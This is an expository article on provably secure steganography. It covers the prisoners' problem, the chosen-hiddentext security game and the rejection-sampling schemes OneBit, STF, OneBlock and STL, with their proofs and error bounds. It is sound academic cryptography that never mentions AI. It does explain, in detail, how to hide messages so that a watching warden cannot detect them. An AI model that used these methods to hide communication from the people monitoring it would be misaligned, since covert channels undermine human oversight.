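# Provably secure steganography from rejection sampling and pseudorandomness

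## What does it mean for a hidden message to be undetectable?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside other communication so that an observer does not notice that the message exists. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) retells Herodotus's story of a warning about Xerxes' plans that reached the Greeks underneath the wax of a writing tablet. Modern programs hide bits in the pixels of photographs or in sound recordings. Steganography had no theory for most of its history. Since 2002, cryptographers have built one, with a precise definition of "undetectable" and proofs that certain schemes meet it.

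The scientific study of steganography began in 1983, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but they can exchange messages only through the warden, who reads everything and will put both in solitary confinement at the first sign of a code. So they have to hide the plan in messages that look like ordinary letters. Simmons had arms control in mind. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities to report the number of missiles but not their location. A country that could hide a few extra bits in the reports would learn more than the treaty permitted. Anderson and Petitcolas call the prison story a ruse to get academics to work on a problem that was then classified.

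Encryption does not help the prisoners, because it hides a message's content but not its existence. A warden who sees a page of unreadable symbols knows that somebody has something to hide. The same problem arises outside prisons. As Anderson and Petitcolas point out, encrypted traffic between a soldier and a hostile government is damning whether or not anyone can read it, and one British police force found that criminals reacted to the mere presence of encrypted radio nearby.

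### Why the subject needed a definition

Before 2002 most designers worked on one medium at a time. The simplest programs wrote the secret into the least significant bits of an image's pixels, where the change is invisible to the eye but easy for an alert third party to find. More sophisticated programs could survive every existing test, but this gave no assurance that they would survive the next one. For example, a program named Hide was designed to withstand the visual and statistical attacks then known, but the computer scientist Westfeld describes a test that detects its changes by examining the three colour components of each pixel together. Another of Westfeld's tests can detect a payload of 0.001 per cent in the output of MP3Stego, which hides data in music files at a very low rate.

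When Anderson and Petitcolas asked what a proof of security for steganography would look like, the field had nothing comparable to the mathematical theory of secrecy that Claude Shannon had developed half a century earlier. In their example, Alice takes raw digital video and hides one encrypted bit per frame, in a single pixel that a secret random string selects. Intuitively, the camera's noise should hide the bit, but they asked whether anyone could prove it. Under their working definition, a scheme is secure if a warden without the key cannot tell raw covertext from stegotext. They suggested modelling the warden as a computer program with limited running time, but noted an obstacle to any such proof, its critical dependence on a model of the covertext.

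Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) supplied the missing model in *Provably Secure Steganography*. They suspected that many earlier proposals had failed because the designers never referred to the probability distribution of normal communication. In their vocabulary, which has become standard, the hiddentext is the secret message, covertext is normal communication with nothing hidden in it, and stegotext is communication that carries a hiddentext.

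### Ordinary communication as a probability distribution

Alice and Bob exchange documents, which are single units of communication such as an email, a network packet, a photograph, an action, or even a pause between two words of a speech. The history, written H, is the sequence of documents already sent. The channel is a rule that assigns to every history a probability distribution over the next document. This distribution describes what Alice would send next if she were hiding nothing.

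Each message must be plausible given the messages sent before it. *New Results on Feasibilities and Limitations of Provable Secure Steganography* (Berndt, 2017), a doctoral thesis, illustrates this with holiday postcards. If Alice has just sent Bob a card from the beach, her next card is unlikely to come from the Antarctic. A scheme that picked each card independently from all the cards Alice might ever send could produce an implausible sequence even if every card was plausible by itself. Network traffic has stricter rules of the same kind. Packets carry consecutive sequence numbers, so a sender who transmitted only the odd-numbered ones would reveal herself immediately, however normal each packet looked.

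A channel must also leave Alice some choice. If only one document can come next, she cannot express anything by sending it. The usual measure of this freedom is min-entropy, which depends only on the most likely document:

h = min over documents d of −log₂ Pr[d | H]

If the most likely next document has probability 1/8, then h = 3 bits. The channel's min-entropy is the smallest value of h over all histories that can occur. Shannon entropy averages over documents instead, which can be misleading here. Suppose Alice sends "OK" half the time and otherwise picks evenly among about a million (2²⁰) longer replies. The channel's Shannon entropy is 11 bits, but its min-entropy is 1 bit, because "OK" has probability 1/2. Min-entropy is more useful because two independent draws from the same distribution coincide with probability at most 2^−h, and a sender searching for a suitable document gains nothing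 by drawing the same one again.

In real conversations, the next document is sometimes almost fully predictable. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford allow for this in the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography* by requiring only that every run of some fixed number of documents has a minimum amount of entropy. Alternatively, the sender can treat n consecutive documents as one larger document, which raises the min-entropy from h to at least nh.

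The model gives Alice a sampling oracle for the channel. Given any history, the oracle returns a fresh document without revealing how probable that document was. This suits channels such as photographs of city streets, where nobody can write down the probability of a given photograph. Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) note in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* that a sender can reasonably be expected to take such photographs, but not to own an algorithm that generates them from random bits. A stegosystem that relies only on this oracle and a bound on the min-entropy is called a black-box stegosystem.

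Hopper and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that anyone who communicates innocently must already be able to draw from the channel, and Alice only has to pretend to be doing that. But the oracle is an idealisation, and they call it the weakest point of their constructions. It has to supply several independent candidates for the same next document, as if Alice could rewind the conversation each time. A person writing emails may not manage that, and a real warden would exploit the failure.

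### What a stegosystem has to do

A stegosystem is a pair of algorithms that share a secret key K, a string of k random bits. The number k is the security parameter, and a larger k makes the scheme harder to break. The encoding algorithm takes the key, a hiddentext m and the history, and produces a sequence of l documents:

Encode(K, m, H) → s₁, s₂, …, s_l

The decoding algorithm takes the key, those documents and the history, and returns a hiddentext. The scheme is correct if Bob usually recovers the hiddentext Alice encoded. In 2002 Hopper and colleagues required only a success probability of at least 2/3, because an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the receiver can repair mistakes, turns any reasonable success rate into a very high one. Dedić and colleagues prefer to state the failure probability, or unreliability, for each scheme.

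It is hard to achieve both correctness and undetectability. Alice could achieve correctness alone by writing the plan out in English, or undetectability alone by ignoring the hiddentext and sending whatever the oracle gives her.

Defining undetectability requires limits on the warden's computation and chance of success. An efficient algorithm may use randomness, but its running time must grow no faster than some polynomial in k, such as k³. A probability is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually drops below 1/k^c. Thus 2^−k and k^(−log k) are negligible, but 1/k¹⁰⁰ is not. Even if an efficient warden repeats an attack that has a negligible chance of success, the overall chance remains negligible. This approach considers only efficient wardens, whereas information-theoretic definitions allow wardens unlimited computing power and measure the gap between stegotext and covertext by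 relative entropy.

### The chosen-hiddentext game

Security is defined by a game in which the warden W, now a program, must determine which of two black boxes it is interacting with.

1. Someone draws a key K at random and keeps it from the warden. The same person connects the warden either to a stegotext oracle or to a covertext oracle, and does not reveal which.
2. The warden studies the channel. It has its own sampling oracle and may draw documents for any history it likes, as often as its running time permits.
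3. The warden sends queries to the mystery oracle. Each query consists of a hiddentext m and a history H, both of the warden's own choosing.
4. The stegotext oracle answers with Encode(K, m, H). The covertext oracle works out how many documents that encoding would contain, and then draws that many from the channel, starting from H and adding each document to the history before it draws the next.
5. After as many queries as it can afford, the warden outputs a single bit, with 1 standing for "stegotext", say.

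The warden's advantage is the difference that the choice of oracle makes to its verdict:

Adv(W) = | Pr[W outputs 1 with the stegotext oracle] − Pr[W outputs 1 with the covertext oracle] |

A warden's advantage is 0 if it always answers "stegotext" or guesses at random, and 1 if it is never wrong. If a fair coin decides which oracle the warden gets, a warden with advantage a that is right at least as often as it is wrong guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + a/2. The scheme's insecurity is the largest advantage any warden can reach within a given running time, number of queries and total length of hiddentext. The scheme is secure for the channel if every efficient warden's advantage is negligible in k.

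As an example of a detectable scheme, suppose that nine in ten of Alice's postcards show a beach and one in ten shows a mountain, each card independent of the rest, and that she encodes 0 as a mountain and 1 as a beach. The warden submits the hiddentext 0 and outputs 1 if a mountain comes back. This always happens with the stegotext oracle and happens a tenth of the time with the covertext oracle, so the advantage is 0.9 after a single card. If Alice encrypts the hiddentext first, the bits she encodes look like coin tosses, and half her cards show mountains. A warden who looks at twenty cards and outputs 1 when at least six show mountains will do so about 98 per cent of the time on stegotext and about 1 per cent of the time on covertext, an advantage of roughly 0.97. The scheme fails even if the encryption is flawless, because encryption makes mountains as likely as beaches, while only a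 tenth of Alice's normal cards show mountains.

If a channel's normal traffic consisted of uniformly random bit strings, a ciphertext that nobody could tell from random bits would be perfect stegotext. Berndt remarks that on such channels the definition of secure steganography coincides with that of the stronger form of secure encryption, whose output looks random. On other channels, steganography is harder because the stegotext must imitate a distribution that somebody else has chosen.

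In a slightly different version of the game, the warden first experiments with the encoder, then chooses one hiddentext and one history, and must classify the single reply. Berndt adapts a standard argument about encryption to show that a warden who can query the mystery oracle q times has at most q times the advantage of one who gets a single reply, so the insecurity is negligible in one game exactly when it is negligible in the other. Katzenbeisser and Petitcolas (2002), in *Defining security in steganographic systems*, independently proposed a similar game, in which a judge gives the attacker an object and the attacker must say whether it hides anything. They left constructing a provably secure scheme as an open problem.

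### Why the warden knows everything except the key

The warden in this game knows both algorithms and the history, can sample from the channel, and picks the hiddentexts. In the 2009 version, Hopper and colleagues also let it ask for the exact probability of any history, which Alice cannot do. It lacks only the key and the bit that identifies which oracle it faces.

Part of the reason is a rule that the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated in 1883, that security should depend only on the key, even if the enemy knows the method. Methods leak, and people can inspect widely used programs. The definition deliberately treats the two sides' knowledge of the channel differently. Alice should not have to rely on a detailed theory of her own photographs, because the theory might be wrong. The warden certainly has some idea of what a normal photograph or email looks like, and Dedić and colleagues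 think it imprudent to assume that the warden knows only what a few samples would reveal. They therefore let the warden's program contain a description of the channel, up to some fixed length.

Wardens sometimes know or influence what people want to say in secret, so it makes sense to let the warden choose the hiddentexts. For example, an official who feeds a false report to a suspected informer has a good idea of what the informer's next hiddentext will contain. If a scheme is secure even when the warden chooses every word, nobody has to estimate how much a real warden could guess.

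The definition restricts the warden in two ways. If Alice and Bob keep a counter so that no two encodings use the same value, the warden may not force the counter to repeat. The warden may also only watch. Security against a warden who tampers with the documents, or sends documents to Bob to see how he reacts, requires a stronger definition.

### What a proof can establish

No one can test a scheme against every efficient warden, so cryptographers show that detecting the scheme would be at least as hard as solving some problem already believed to be hard. These problems come from a small family of basic tools.

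A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output on a random input, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces that output with more than negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes of equal length is a well-known candidate, because the product is quick to compute and nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from it on an ordinary computer.

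A pseudorandom generator (PRG) stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient observer can tell from truly random bits. Two people who share a seed can therefore behave as if they shared a much longer random string. *Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* (2009) describes a stegosystem based directly on a PRG.

A pseudorandom function (PRF) does something similar for whole tables of values. Imagine a truly random function as a book that lists every possible input with the result of a fresh coin toss beside it. For inputs of 128 bits the book would need 2¹²⁸ entries, far too many to write down. A PRF replaces the book with a short key K: anyone who has the key can compute F_K(x) quickly for any x, and an efficient program A that lacks the key and can only submit inputs and look at the answers cannot tell F_K from a random function f. The measure of its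 success has the same shape as the warden's advantage:

Adv_PRF(A) = | Pr[A outputs 1 with F_K] − Pr[A outputs 1 with f] |

PRGs and PRFs exist if and only if one-way functions exist, and one can construct both from any one-way function.

Suppose that a stegosystem uses its key only in a PRF, which Alice uses to decide what each document stands for, and that some warden W detects the scheme with advantage 0.1. Hopper and colleagues show how to turn W into a program A that attacks the PRF. A receives a function g, which is either F_K or a random function, and must determine which. It runs W and answers W's queries in place of the mystery oracle. Whenever W submits a hiddentext and a history, A runs Alice's encoding procedure with g in place of F_K and returns the resulting documents. When W outputs its guess, A outputs the same guess.

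If g is F_K, then W is seeing exactly what the stegotext oracle would have sent, so A outputs 1 exactly as often as W does with that oracle. If g is a random function, and if encoding with a random function yields documents distributed precisely as the channel distributes them, then W is seeing covertext, and A outputs 1 as often as W does with the covertext oracle. Subtract one probability from the other, and A's advantage against the PRF equals W's advantage against the stegosystem. It is 0.1, and the PRF is broken. Cryptographers call such an argument a reduction. Since it works for every warden, it gives a bound on the whole scheme:

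insecurity of the stegosystem (time t, q queries) ≤ insecurity of the PRF (time t + qT, q′ evaluations)

Here T is the time one encoding takes and q′ is the number of times the q encodings evaluate the function. For example, if no program running for 2⁸⁰ steps can recognise the PRF with advantage above 2^−40, then no warden running for slightly fewer steps can detect the hidden messages with advantage above 2^−40, provided its queries stay within the corresponding limit. The guarantee depends on the PRF being secure. A warden might still succeed, but its designers would then have broken a tool that much of the rest of cryptography depends on.

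To imitate Alice, A has to draw documents from the channel, so the PRF must resist attackers who also have access to the channel, a requirement peculiar to steganography. Suppose a correspondent's next letter always contained the prime factors of whatever number appeared in the previous one. Access to that channel would make anything that relies on the difficulty of factoring insecure. Hopper and colleagues assume that the channel is not of this kind. They consider the assumption harmless in practice because, if such a channel existed, people would already have concluded that the PRF was insecure.

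To complete the argument, the designer of a stegosystem must ensure that encoding with a truly random function reproduces the channel's distribution exactly, for every hiddentext and every history, even though Alice chooses her documents to convey something. This condition is purely probabilistic, so whether it holds does not depend on the warden's computing power.

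## How can discarding samples hide a bit without changing the distribution?

Alice can hide a bit by secretly labelling every possible document 0 or 1 and favouring documents with the label she wants. The idea goes back to Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*. He imagined Alice writing a letter on a computer that uses a keyed hash function to derive one bit from each sentence. Such a function scrambles text of any length into a short value that depends on a secret key. The computer beeps when the bit is wrong, at about every other sentence, and Alice rewrites that sentence. Bob uses the same key to read the bits from the finished letter. Anderson warned that if Alice keeps changing "is able" to "can", the warden may notice that her habits have shifted.

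Hopper and colleagues wrote in 2002 that their scheme was, apart from small differences, an old one, and that the proof was the new part. In their scheme, the sender, Alice, draws a document from the channel and sends it unedited if its label matches the bit she wants to hide. If it doesn't match, she discards it, draws another, and sends that one unedited, whatever its label.

### The OneBit scheme

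Alice and Bob share a key K for a PRF that takes a number and a document and returns a single bit. They also share a counter N, which need not be secret. To send the bit m in l documents after a history H, Alice repeats these steps for i = 1, 2, …, l:

1. She draws a document x from the channel, given H.
2. She computes F_K(N + i, x). If the result is m, she sends x.
3. If the result is the other bit, she discards x, draws a second document x′ after the same history, and sends x′ without checking it.
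4. She adds the document she sent to H.

Bob computes F_K(N + i, s_i) for each document s_i he receives. He decodes a 1 if more than half of the results are 1, and a 0 otherwise. Then both add l to the counter. Bob doesn't need to sample from the channel. Alice needs one and a half draws per document on average, and at most two.

The two draws must be independent and follow the same history, which is hard for a person writing letters but easy for some programs. Encryption software normally mixes fresh random bits into each ciphertext, so it can encrypt the same message twice and choose between the results. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017), in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective*, use rejection sampling in this way to show how a doctored encryption program could leak its user's key through ciphertexts that look normal.

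Alice often sends the wrong bit because she doesn't check the second draw, but stopping at two draws keeps the proof to a few lines. The version that Hopper and colleagues first published, in which she kept drawing for longer, contained an error that they had to correct.

### Why each document keeps its channel probability

Replace the PRF by a truly random function f, so that every label is the result of a fair coin toss. Take any document c, and let p be its probability under the channel after the current history. Alice sends c in exactly two cases. Either the first draw is c and has the right label, or the first draw has the wrong label and the second draw is c. Therefore

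Pr[Alice sends c] = Pr[x = c and f(N + i, x) = m] + Pr[f(N + i, x) ≠ m and x′ = c]

= ½·p + ½·p = p

The first term is ½·p because the label of c is a fair coin toss, independent of whether Alice draws c. The second is also ½·p because the first draw has the wrong label half the time, and the second draw is independent of the first draw and its label. The result is the same for m = 0 and m = 1, so choosing the hiddentext does not help the warden.

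The postcard example illustrates how Alice can favour some documents without leaving a trace. Nine in ten postcards show a beach and one in ten a mountain. Suppose Alice wants to send a 1. Each picture is labelled 0 or 1, and the four possible labellings are equally likely.

| Label of beach | Label of mountain | Chance she sends a beach | Chance she sends a mountain | Chance the card carries a 1 |
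|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.545 |

If both pictures have the label 1, Alice sends her first draw. If both have the label 0, she sends her second. Either way the card is an ordinary sample. If only the beach has the label 1, she sends a mountain only after drawing two in a row, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so she sends a beach with probability 0.99. If only the mountain has the label 1, she sends a beach only after drawing two in a row, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These are 0.09 above and 0.09 below the beach's ordinary probability of 0.9, so the errors cancel.

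*Efficient Steganography with Provable Security Guarantees* gives the general formula behind the table. For a fixed labelling, let r be the total probability of all documents with the wrong label. If a document has probability p in the channel, Alice sends it with probability p(1 + r) when its label is right and pr when its label is wrong. So a fixed labelling nearly always distorts the channel, and anyone who knew the labels could detect the distortion.

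To average over labellings, suppose first that c has the right label. The other documents have total probability 1 − p, and on average half of it falls on the wrong side, so r averages (1 − p)/2. If c has the wrong label, c itself counts towards r, which then averages p + (1 − p)/2. Each case occurs half the time, and the overall probability is

½·p·[1 + (1 − p)/2] + ½·p·[p + (1 − p)/2] = p

### What the counter is for

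The cancellation works only if Alice uses each labelling for a single document. Suppose she dropped the counter and kept the same labels throughout, and a warden had her encode the bit 1 in each of a thousand postcards. A thousand normal postcards would include about 100 mountains, but hers would include about 10 with the labels in the third row of the table and about 190 with those in the fourth. If the warden answered "stegotext" whenever the count fell outside 55 to 145, he would catch her under two of the four labellings and almost never accuse her wrongly, which gives him an advantage of about 0.5.

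Decoding would fail too. Under the second and fourth labellings, most cards carry the wrong bit, so Bob would decode the wrong hiddentext half the time, no matter how many cards Alice sent.

Feeding N + i into the function gives each position its own labelling, independent of all the others, so the warden sees only one document per labelling. Whatever he has seen so far, the next document has its channel probability, and multiplying these probabilities gives the covertext distribution for the whole sequence. Security holds even if he knows N, because without the key he cannot infer anything about a document's labels from its position. The counter must never repeat, so the definition of security forbids the warden to make it do so.

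Keeping the sender's and receiver's counters synchronized is difficult because, as Dedić and colleagues point out, documents may get lost or arrive out of order. In ordinary encryption the sender can attach the counter to the ciphertext, but here that would reveal the hidden communication, and hiding the counter would require the same kind of scheme that the counter is supposed to support.

Hopper and colleagues offer a way round this in 2009. Alice begins each message with a run of ordinary documents that carry nothing, and she and Bob apply a second PRF to this run to obtain the starting value of the counter. Two messages can clash only if their opening runs are identical or if the second PRF happens to give the same value for both. If the counter has b bits and the run has min-entropy e, then over q messages this adds at most

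½·q(q − 1)·(2^(−b/2) + 2^−e)

to the insecurity, apart from the insecurity of the second PRF. With a 128-bit counter, 64 bits of min-entropy in each run and a thousand messages, the addition is below 10⁻¹³. A postcard from Alice's channel has only about 0.15 bits of min-entropy, however, so each message would have to begin with some 420 cards that carry nothing.

Berndt and Liśkiewicz describe a variant with no counter. The PRF assigns each document a position in the hiddentext and a bit, and Alice looks for a document whose bit matches the hiddentext at that position. The positions come up at random, so she continues until each has appeared. For n bits, about n(ln n + β) documents reduce the chance of missing a position to e^−β. For 128 bits, some 1,260 documents leave a 0.7 per cent chance of a gap. But a repeated document gets the same position and bit each time, so this variant is secure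 only if repeats are rare. Their bound on its insecurity includes a term that grows with n⁴·2^−h, which makes it useless for postcards.

### From a warden to an attack on the PRF

The lemma assumes a random function, and Alice has only a PRF. The reduction of Hopper and colleagues bridges the gap: a program A runs the warden W, does Alice's encoding with the function it has to identify, and copies W's verdict. That argument works if encoding with a random function reproduces the channel's distribution exactly, which the lemma proves for OneBit. A adds l to N after each query, so no position repeats, and each document that W receives has its channel probability given everything W has seen before. This remains true if W chooses its later queries in the light of earlier answers. With T again standing for the time of one encoding, the bound becomes

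insecurity of OneBit (time t, q queries) ≤ insecurity of the PRF (time t + qT, 2ql evaluations)

The figure 2ql allows two evaluations per document. One would do, because Alice sends the second draw whatever its label.

The right-hand side does not depend on how varied the channel is. If Alice used a truly random function instead of the PRF, even a warden with unlimited computing power would have an advantage of exactly zero, so the whole risk of detection comes from the PRF. A less varied channel instead makes Alice's communication less reliable. In the extreme case, where only one document can ever come next, Alice is perfectly safe but Bob learns nothing.

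### How many documents one bit needs

Let x and x′ be two independent draws after the same history. The first has the right label with probability ½. Otherwise Alice sends the second, which can have the right label only if it is a different document, because a document has just one label at any position. When the two differ, their labels are separate coin tosses, and the first is wrong and the second right with probability ¼. So

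Pr[a document carries the right bit] = ½ + ¼·Pr[x ≠ x′]

Two postcards match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and differ with probability 0.18, so a document carries the right bit with probability 0.5 + 0.18/4 = 0.545, as shown at the foot of the table. On a channel with four equally likely documents, two draws differ with probability 0.75, which raises the probability of the right bit to 0.6875. This probability never exceeds 0.75, so at least a quarter of the documents carry the wrong bit on any channel.

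Bob's majority vote turns this slight bias into a reliable bit. Write d for the excess over ½, which is 0.045 for the postcards and 0.1875 for the four documents. On average a fraction ½ + d of the l documents carries the right bit, and Bob goes wrong only if the actual fraction is ½ or less. A standard bound on sums of independent random variables, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

Pr[Bob decodes the wrong bit] ≤ exp(−2ld²)

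For an error of at most 1 per cent, l must be at least ln(100)/(2d²), where ln(100) is about 4.605. For the postcards this is 4.605/0.00405, or about 1,140 cards for one hidden bit. For four equally likely documents it is 4.605/0.0703, or 66 documents. The bound overestimates the number needed, which a normal approximation puts at roughly 660 cards and 33 documents. By both estimates, halving the excess quadruples the number of documents.

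These figures assume a random function. Using the PRF F_K instead can increase the error by at most the PRF's insecurity. If the vote failed noticeably more often with F_K, a program could tell F_K from a random function by encoding a random bit and checking whether the majority vote was wrong.

The calculation for the postcards also uses the exact probabilities of the two pictures, which a black-box sender does not have. If she knows only the min-entropy h, she can use the fact that two draws match with probability at most 2^−h:

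Pr[a document carries the right bit] ≥ ½ + ¼·(1 − 2^−h)

For the four equally likely documents, h is 2 and the bound equals the true value. For the postcards, the bound guarantees only 0.525, so Alice would have to plan for about 3,700 cards instead of 1,140.

Alice needs more documents when she cannot vary some of them. Suppose only one document in ten offers four equally likely choices and the other nine are forced. A forced document still has a random label, so its contribution to Bob's vote is equally likely to be right or wrong. The average excess falls by a factor of ten, to 0.01875, and the number of documents the bound requires rises a hundredfold, to about 6,550.

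### Longer hiddentexts

MultiBit, the version for longer hiddentexts, runs OneBit once for each bit and advances the counter after each run. The security proof still holds because MultiBit never uses the same labelling twice, but the error per bit has to be smaller. With 66 documents per bit and a 1 per cent chance of error in each bit, a 128-bit hiddentext might arrive intact only 28 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of any error below 1 per cent, the bound requires 135 documents per bit on the channel with four documents, or about 17,000 in all, and Alice would need almost 300,000 postcards.

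Repeating each bit is a crude way to correct errors. In 2002 Hopper and colleagues instead applied an error-correcting code to the whole hiddentext and sent each bit of the result in a single document. They estimated that the code would roughly double the length, which was much too optimistic. When each bit arrives wrong with probability e, no code can reliably carry more than

1 − e·log₂(1/e) − (1 − e)·log₂(1/(1 − e))

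hidden bits per document. On the channel with four equally likely documents that means at least 10 documents for each hidden bit, and with the postcards at least 171. Even on the richest channels, where e is close to ¼, Dedić and colleagues put the minimum at about five.

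## How can a document carry several bits?

A natural way to send several bits per document is to have the PRF return w bits instead of one. Alice draws documents until she finds one whose PRF value equals the next w bits of her hiddentext. Each draw matches with probability 2^−w, so she needs 2^w draws on average, which is 16 for four bits and about a thousand for ten. Bob applies the PRF to the document he receives to recover the w bits, with no majority vote. On a varied channel he would almost never make a mistake. But the scheme does not reproduce the channel's distribution exactly, because Alice sometimes draws the same document twice.

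### The bias from repeated draws

One bit per postcard is enough to show the problem. Suppose Alice uses new labels for every card, as in OneBit, but now keeps drawing until she finds a card labelled 1. If beach and mountain have the same label, she either sends her first draw or gives up after many attempts and sends her last, and both are ordinary samples, with a 0.9 chance of a beach. If only the beach has the label 1, she always sends a beach. If only the mountain has it, she always sends a mountain, however long she has to wait for one. The overall probability of a beach is

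(0.9 + 0.9 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.70

Suppose a warden has Alice encode one bit and answers "stegotext" if a mountain comes back. The warden gives that answer with probability 0.30 on stegotext and 0.10 on covertext, an advantage of 0.2 from a single card. The counter does not prevent this, because the distortion arises within one position.

OneBit is exact because Alice never checks the second draw. With a limit of three or more draws, she does check it, and if it is the document she has just rejected, she is certain to reject it again. A proof that treats every check as a new coin toss is therefore wrong. Common documents are rejected this way most often, because they are the most likely to be drawn again. With a limit of three, for example, Alice sends a beach with probability 0.882 instead of 0.9.

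Hopper and colleagues made this mistake in the 2002 extended abstract of *Provably Secure Steganography*. They let Alice draw up to k times for each bit, where k is the key length, and claimed that with a random function her output would have exactly the channel's distribution. According to Dedić and colleagues, the cryptographers Lea Kissner, Tal Malkin and Omer Reingold found the flaw and told the authors privately. In the full version of September 2002, Hopper and colleagues thanked the three and cut the limit to two draws, which they described as correcting "a small error".

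The correction made the scheme less reliable. On a channel with one bit of min-entropy, the chance that a document carries the wrong bit rose from about 1/4 to as much as 3/8. The correction also ruled out sending several bits per document, since two draws produce a given four-bit value only about one time in eight.

### A new coin toss for every draw

To keep drawing safely, Alice must accept each draw with probability 2^−w, whatever the document is and whatever she has drawn before. The stateful scheme of Dedić and colleagues, called STF, achieves this with extra randomness. For each block of w bits, Alice adds 1 to the shared counter N and then repeats these steps until she sends something:

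1. She draws a document x from the channel, given H.
2. If x is new at this position, she computes F_K(N, x) and sends x if the result equals the block.
3. If she has already drawn x at this position, she ignores the PRF, picks w random bits, and sends x if those bits happen to equal the block.

Bob computes F_K(N, s) for the document s he receives.

Hopper and colleagues solve the problem in their 2009 scheme OneBlock by counting how often each document has come up and feeding the count into the PRF along with the position and the document. The first beach card at position N gives the input (N, 1, beach) and the second gives (N, 2, beach). No input occurs twice, so a random function would return an independent value each time, and Alice needs no extra random bits. Bob doesn't know the count and assumes it was 1. Hopper had described a scheme of this kind in his 2004 doctoral thesis, and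 Dedić and colleagues arrived at theirs independently.

The security proof is now as short as the one for OneBit. Replace the PRF by a random function, and let p be the channel probability of some document c. Alice sends c on her jth draw if she rejects j − 1 draws, draws c, and accepts it. Adding up over all j gives

Pr[Alice sends c] = Σ (1 − 2^−w)^(j−1) · 2^−w · p = p

The reduction from the warden to the PRF then works as before, with about l·2^w evaluations for l documents. As with OneBit, the resulting insecurity bound does not depend on the channel's min-entropy.

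The price is an occasional decoding error. Whenever Alice sends a repeated document, Bob reads the wrong block: she rejected that document the first time because its PRF value was wrong, and Bob computes the same value. She makes 2^w − 1 unsuccessful draws on average, and each coincides with the document she finally sends with probability at most 2^−h. Therefore

Pr[a document carries the wrong block] ≤ (2^w − 1)·2^−h < 2^(w−h)

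On a channel with h = 20, sending four bits per document causes errors in fewer than one in 65,000 documents. On the channel with four equally likely documents, STF delivers a single bit correctly with probability 0.8, compared with 0.6875 for OneBit. On more varied channels, STF's reliability approaches 1, well above OneBit's upper limit of 0.75.

OneBlock has a second source of error because Alice stops after w·2^w draws and sends the last one even if it decodes to the wrong bits. This limit bounds her running time and does not affect security, but it increases the error by at most e^−w. For w = 4, the limit is 64 draws and the extra error is at most 1.8 per cent, far more than repeats cause at h = 20. STF as described has no limit, so Alice may have to draw for a long time if she is unlucky.

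### Codes and larger documents

Error-correcting codes deal well with the remaining mistakes. Errors at different positions are independent, and a wrong block is equally likely to be any of the other 2^w − 1 values. Alice therefore encodes the hiddentext with a code that treats each block of w bits as one symbol, such as a Reed–Solomon code, before she starts drawing. This cannot endanger her, because STF is secure for every hiddentext. Dedić and colleagues calculate that, if errors affect at most half the documents, suitable codes for long messages can carry nearly

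w − (h + 2)·2^(w−h)

bits per document with almost perfect reliability. For h = 20 and w = 4 the loss is 0.0003 bits. For h = 6 it is two of the four bits.

Treating several consecutive documents as one is more efficient on very predictable channels. A postcard has 0.152 bits of min-entropy, so a group of 132 cards has just over 20. Alice draws whole groups, adding each card to the history before drawing the next, until the PRF value of a group matches her block. At four bits per group, a 128-bit hiddentext takes 32 groups, or 4,224 cards, with a chance of any error below 0.05 per cent. OneBit would take almost 300,000 cards.

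Alice also samples fewer cards this way, about 68,000 on average instead of about 450,000. But the sampling oracle's task is harder, because it must repeatedly go back 132 cards and produce a new plausible sequence, while OneBit only requires an alternative to a single card. Alice and Bob must also agree on where each group begins, which is easy as long as they share a counter.

### Dropping the counter

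Like OneBit, OneBlock and STF need a synchronized counter. Dedić and colleagues also analyse STL, a scheme in which neither party keeps a counter or any other record. It is the naive method from the start of this section with a single permanent labelling. Alice draws until F_K(x) equals her block or she has made M draws, and Bob computes F_K(s).

A permanent labelling gave Alice away in the postcard example, and it also does so on a channel with only two documents, A and B, each with probability ½. Suppose the warden submits a hiddentext of twenty zeros. With probability ½ the two documents have different labels, and Alice then sends the one labelled 0 twenty times. Twenty normal documents are identical only about once in 524,000 cases, so a warden who answers "stegotext" whenever he sees twenty identical documents has an advantage of almost 0.5. If Alice used new labels at each position,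 her method would be perfectly secure on this channel, because A and B are interchangeable.

A permanent labelling is safe when Alice hardly ever sees a document twice, because each label is then a coin toss that she uses only once. *Simple Stateless Steganography* (Reyzin and Russell, 2003) first showed that the original 2002 construction could securely carry several bits per document on high-entropy channels. That paper became part of the work of Dedić and colleagues, who say they revived the old construction and that only its analysis is new.

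That analysis is a hybrid argument, a standard technique in which one changes a procedure in small steps and adds up how much each step could alter the output. It turns Alice's encoder into an honest sampler in four steps:

1. Replace the PRF by a random function. A warden who notices the change has broken the PRF.
2. Make the encoder remember everything it has drawn and abort as soon as a document comes up again or it exceeds the limit M. The output changes only if the encoder aborts.
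3. Replace the random function by w new random bits for each draw. The output does not change at all, since the encoder never looks up the same document twice.
4. Remove the rule about aborting. The output changes only in cases where the encoder would have aborted. It now keeps or discards each document by coin tosses that are unrelated to the document, so it produces covertext.

The warden's advantage is therefore at most the insecurity of the PRF plus twice the probability of aborting. For l documents, Alice makes about l·2^w draws, which form roughly ½·(l·2^w)² pairs, and each pair matches with probability at most 2^−h. Twice the chance of a match is thus about l²·2^(2w−h). The full bound on the insecurity, apart from that of the PRF, is

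2^−h·[l(l + 1)·2^(2w) − l(l + 3)·2^w + 2l] + 2l·(1 − 2^−w)^M

The last term accounts for the limit on draws and is negligible for w = 4 and M = 1,000. The number l has to include every document that Alice ever sends under the same key.

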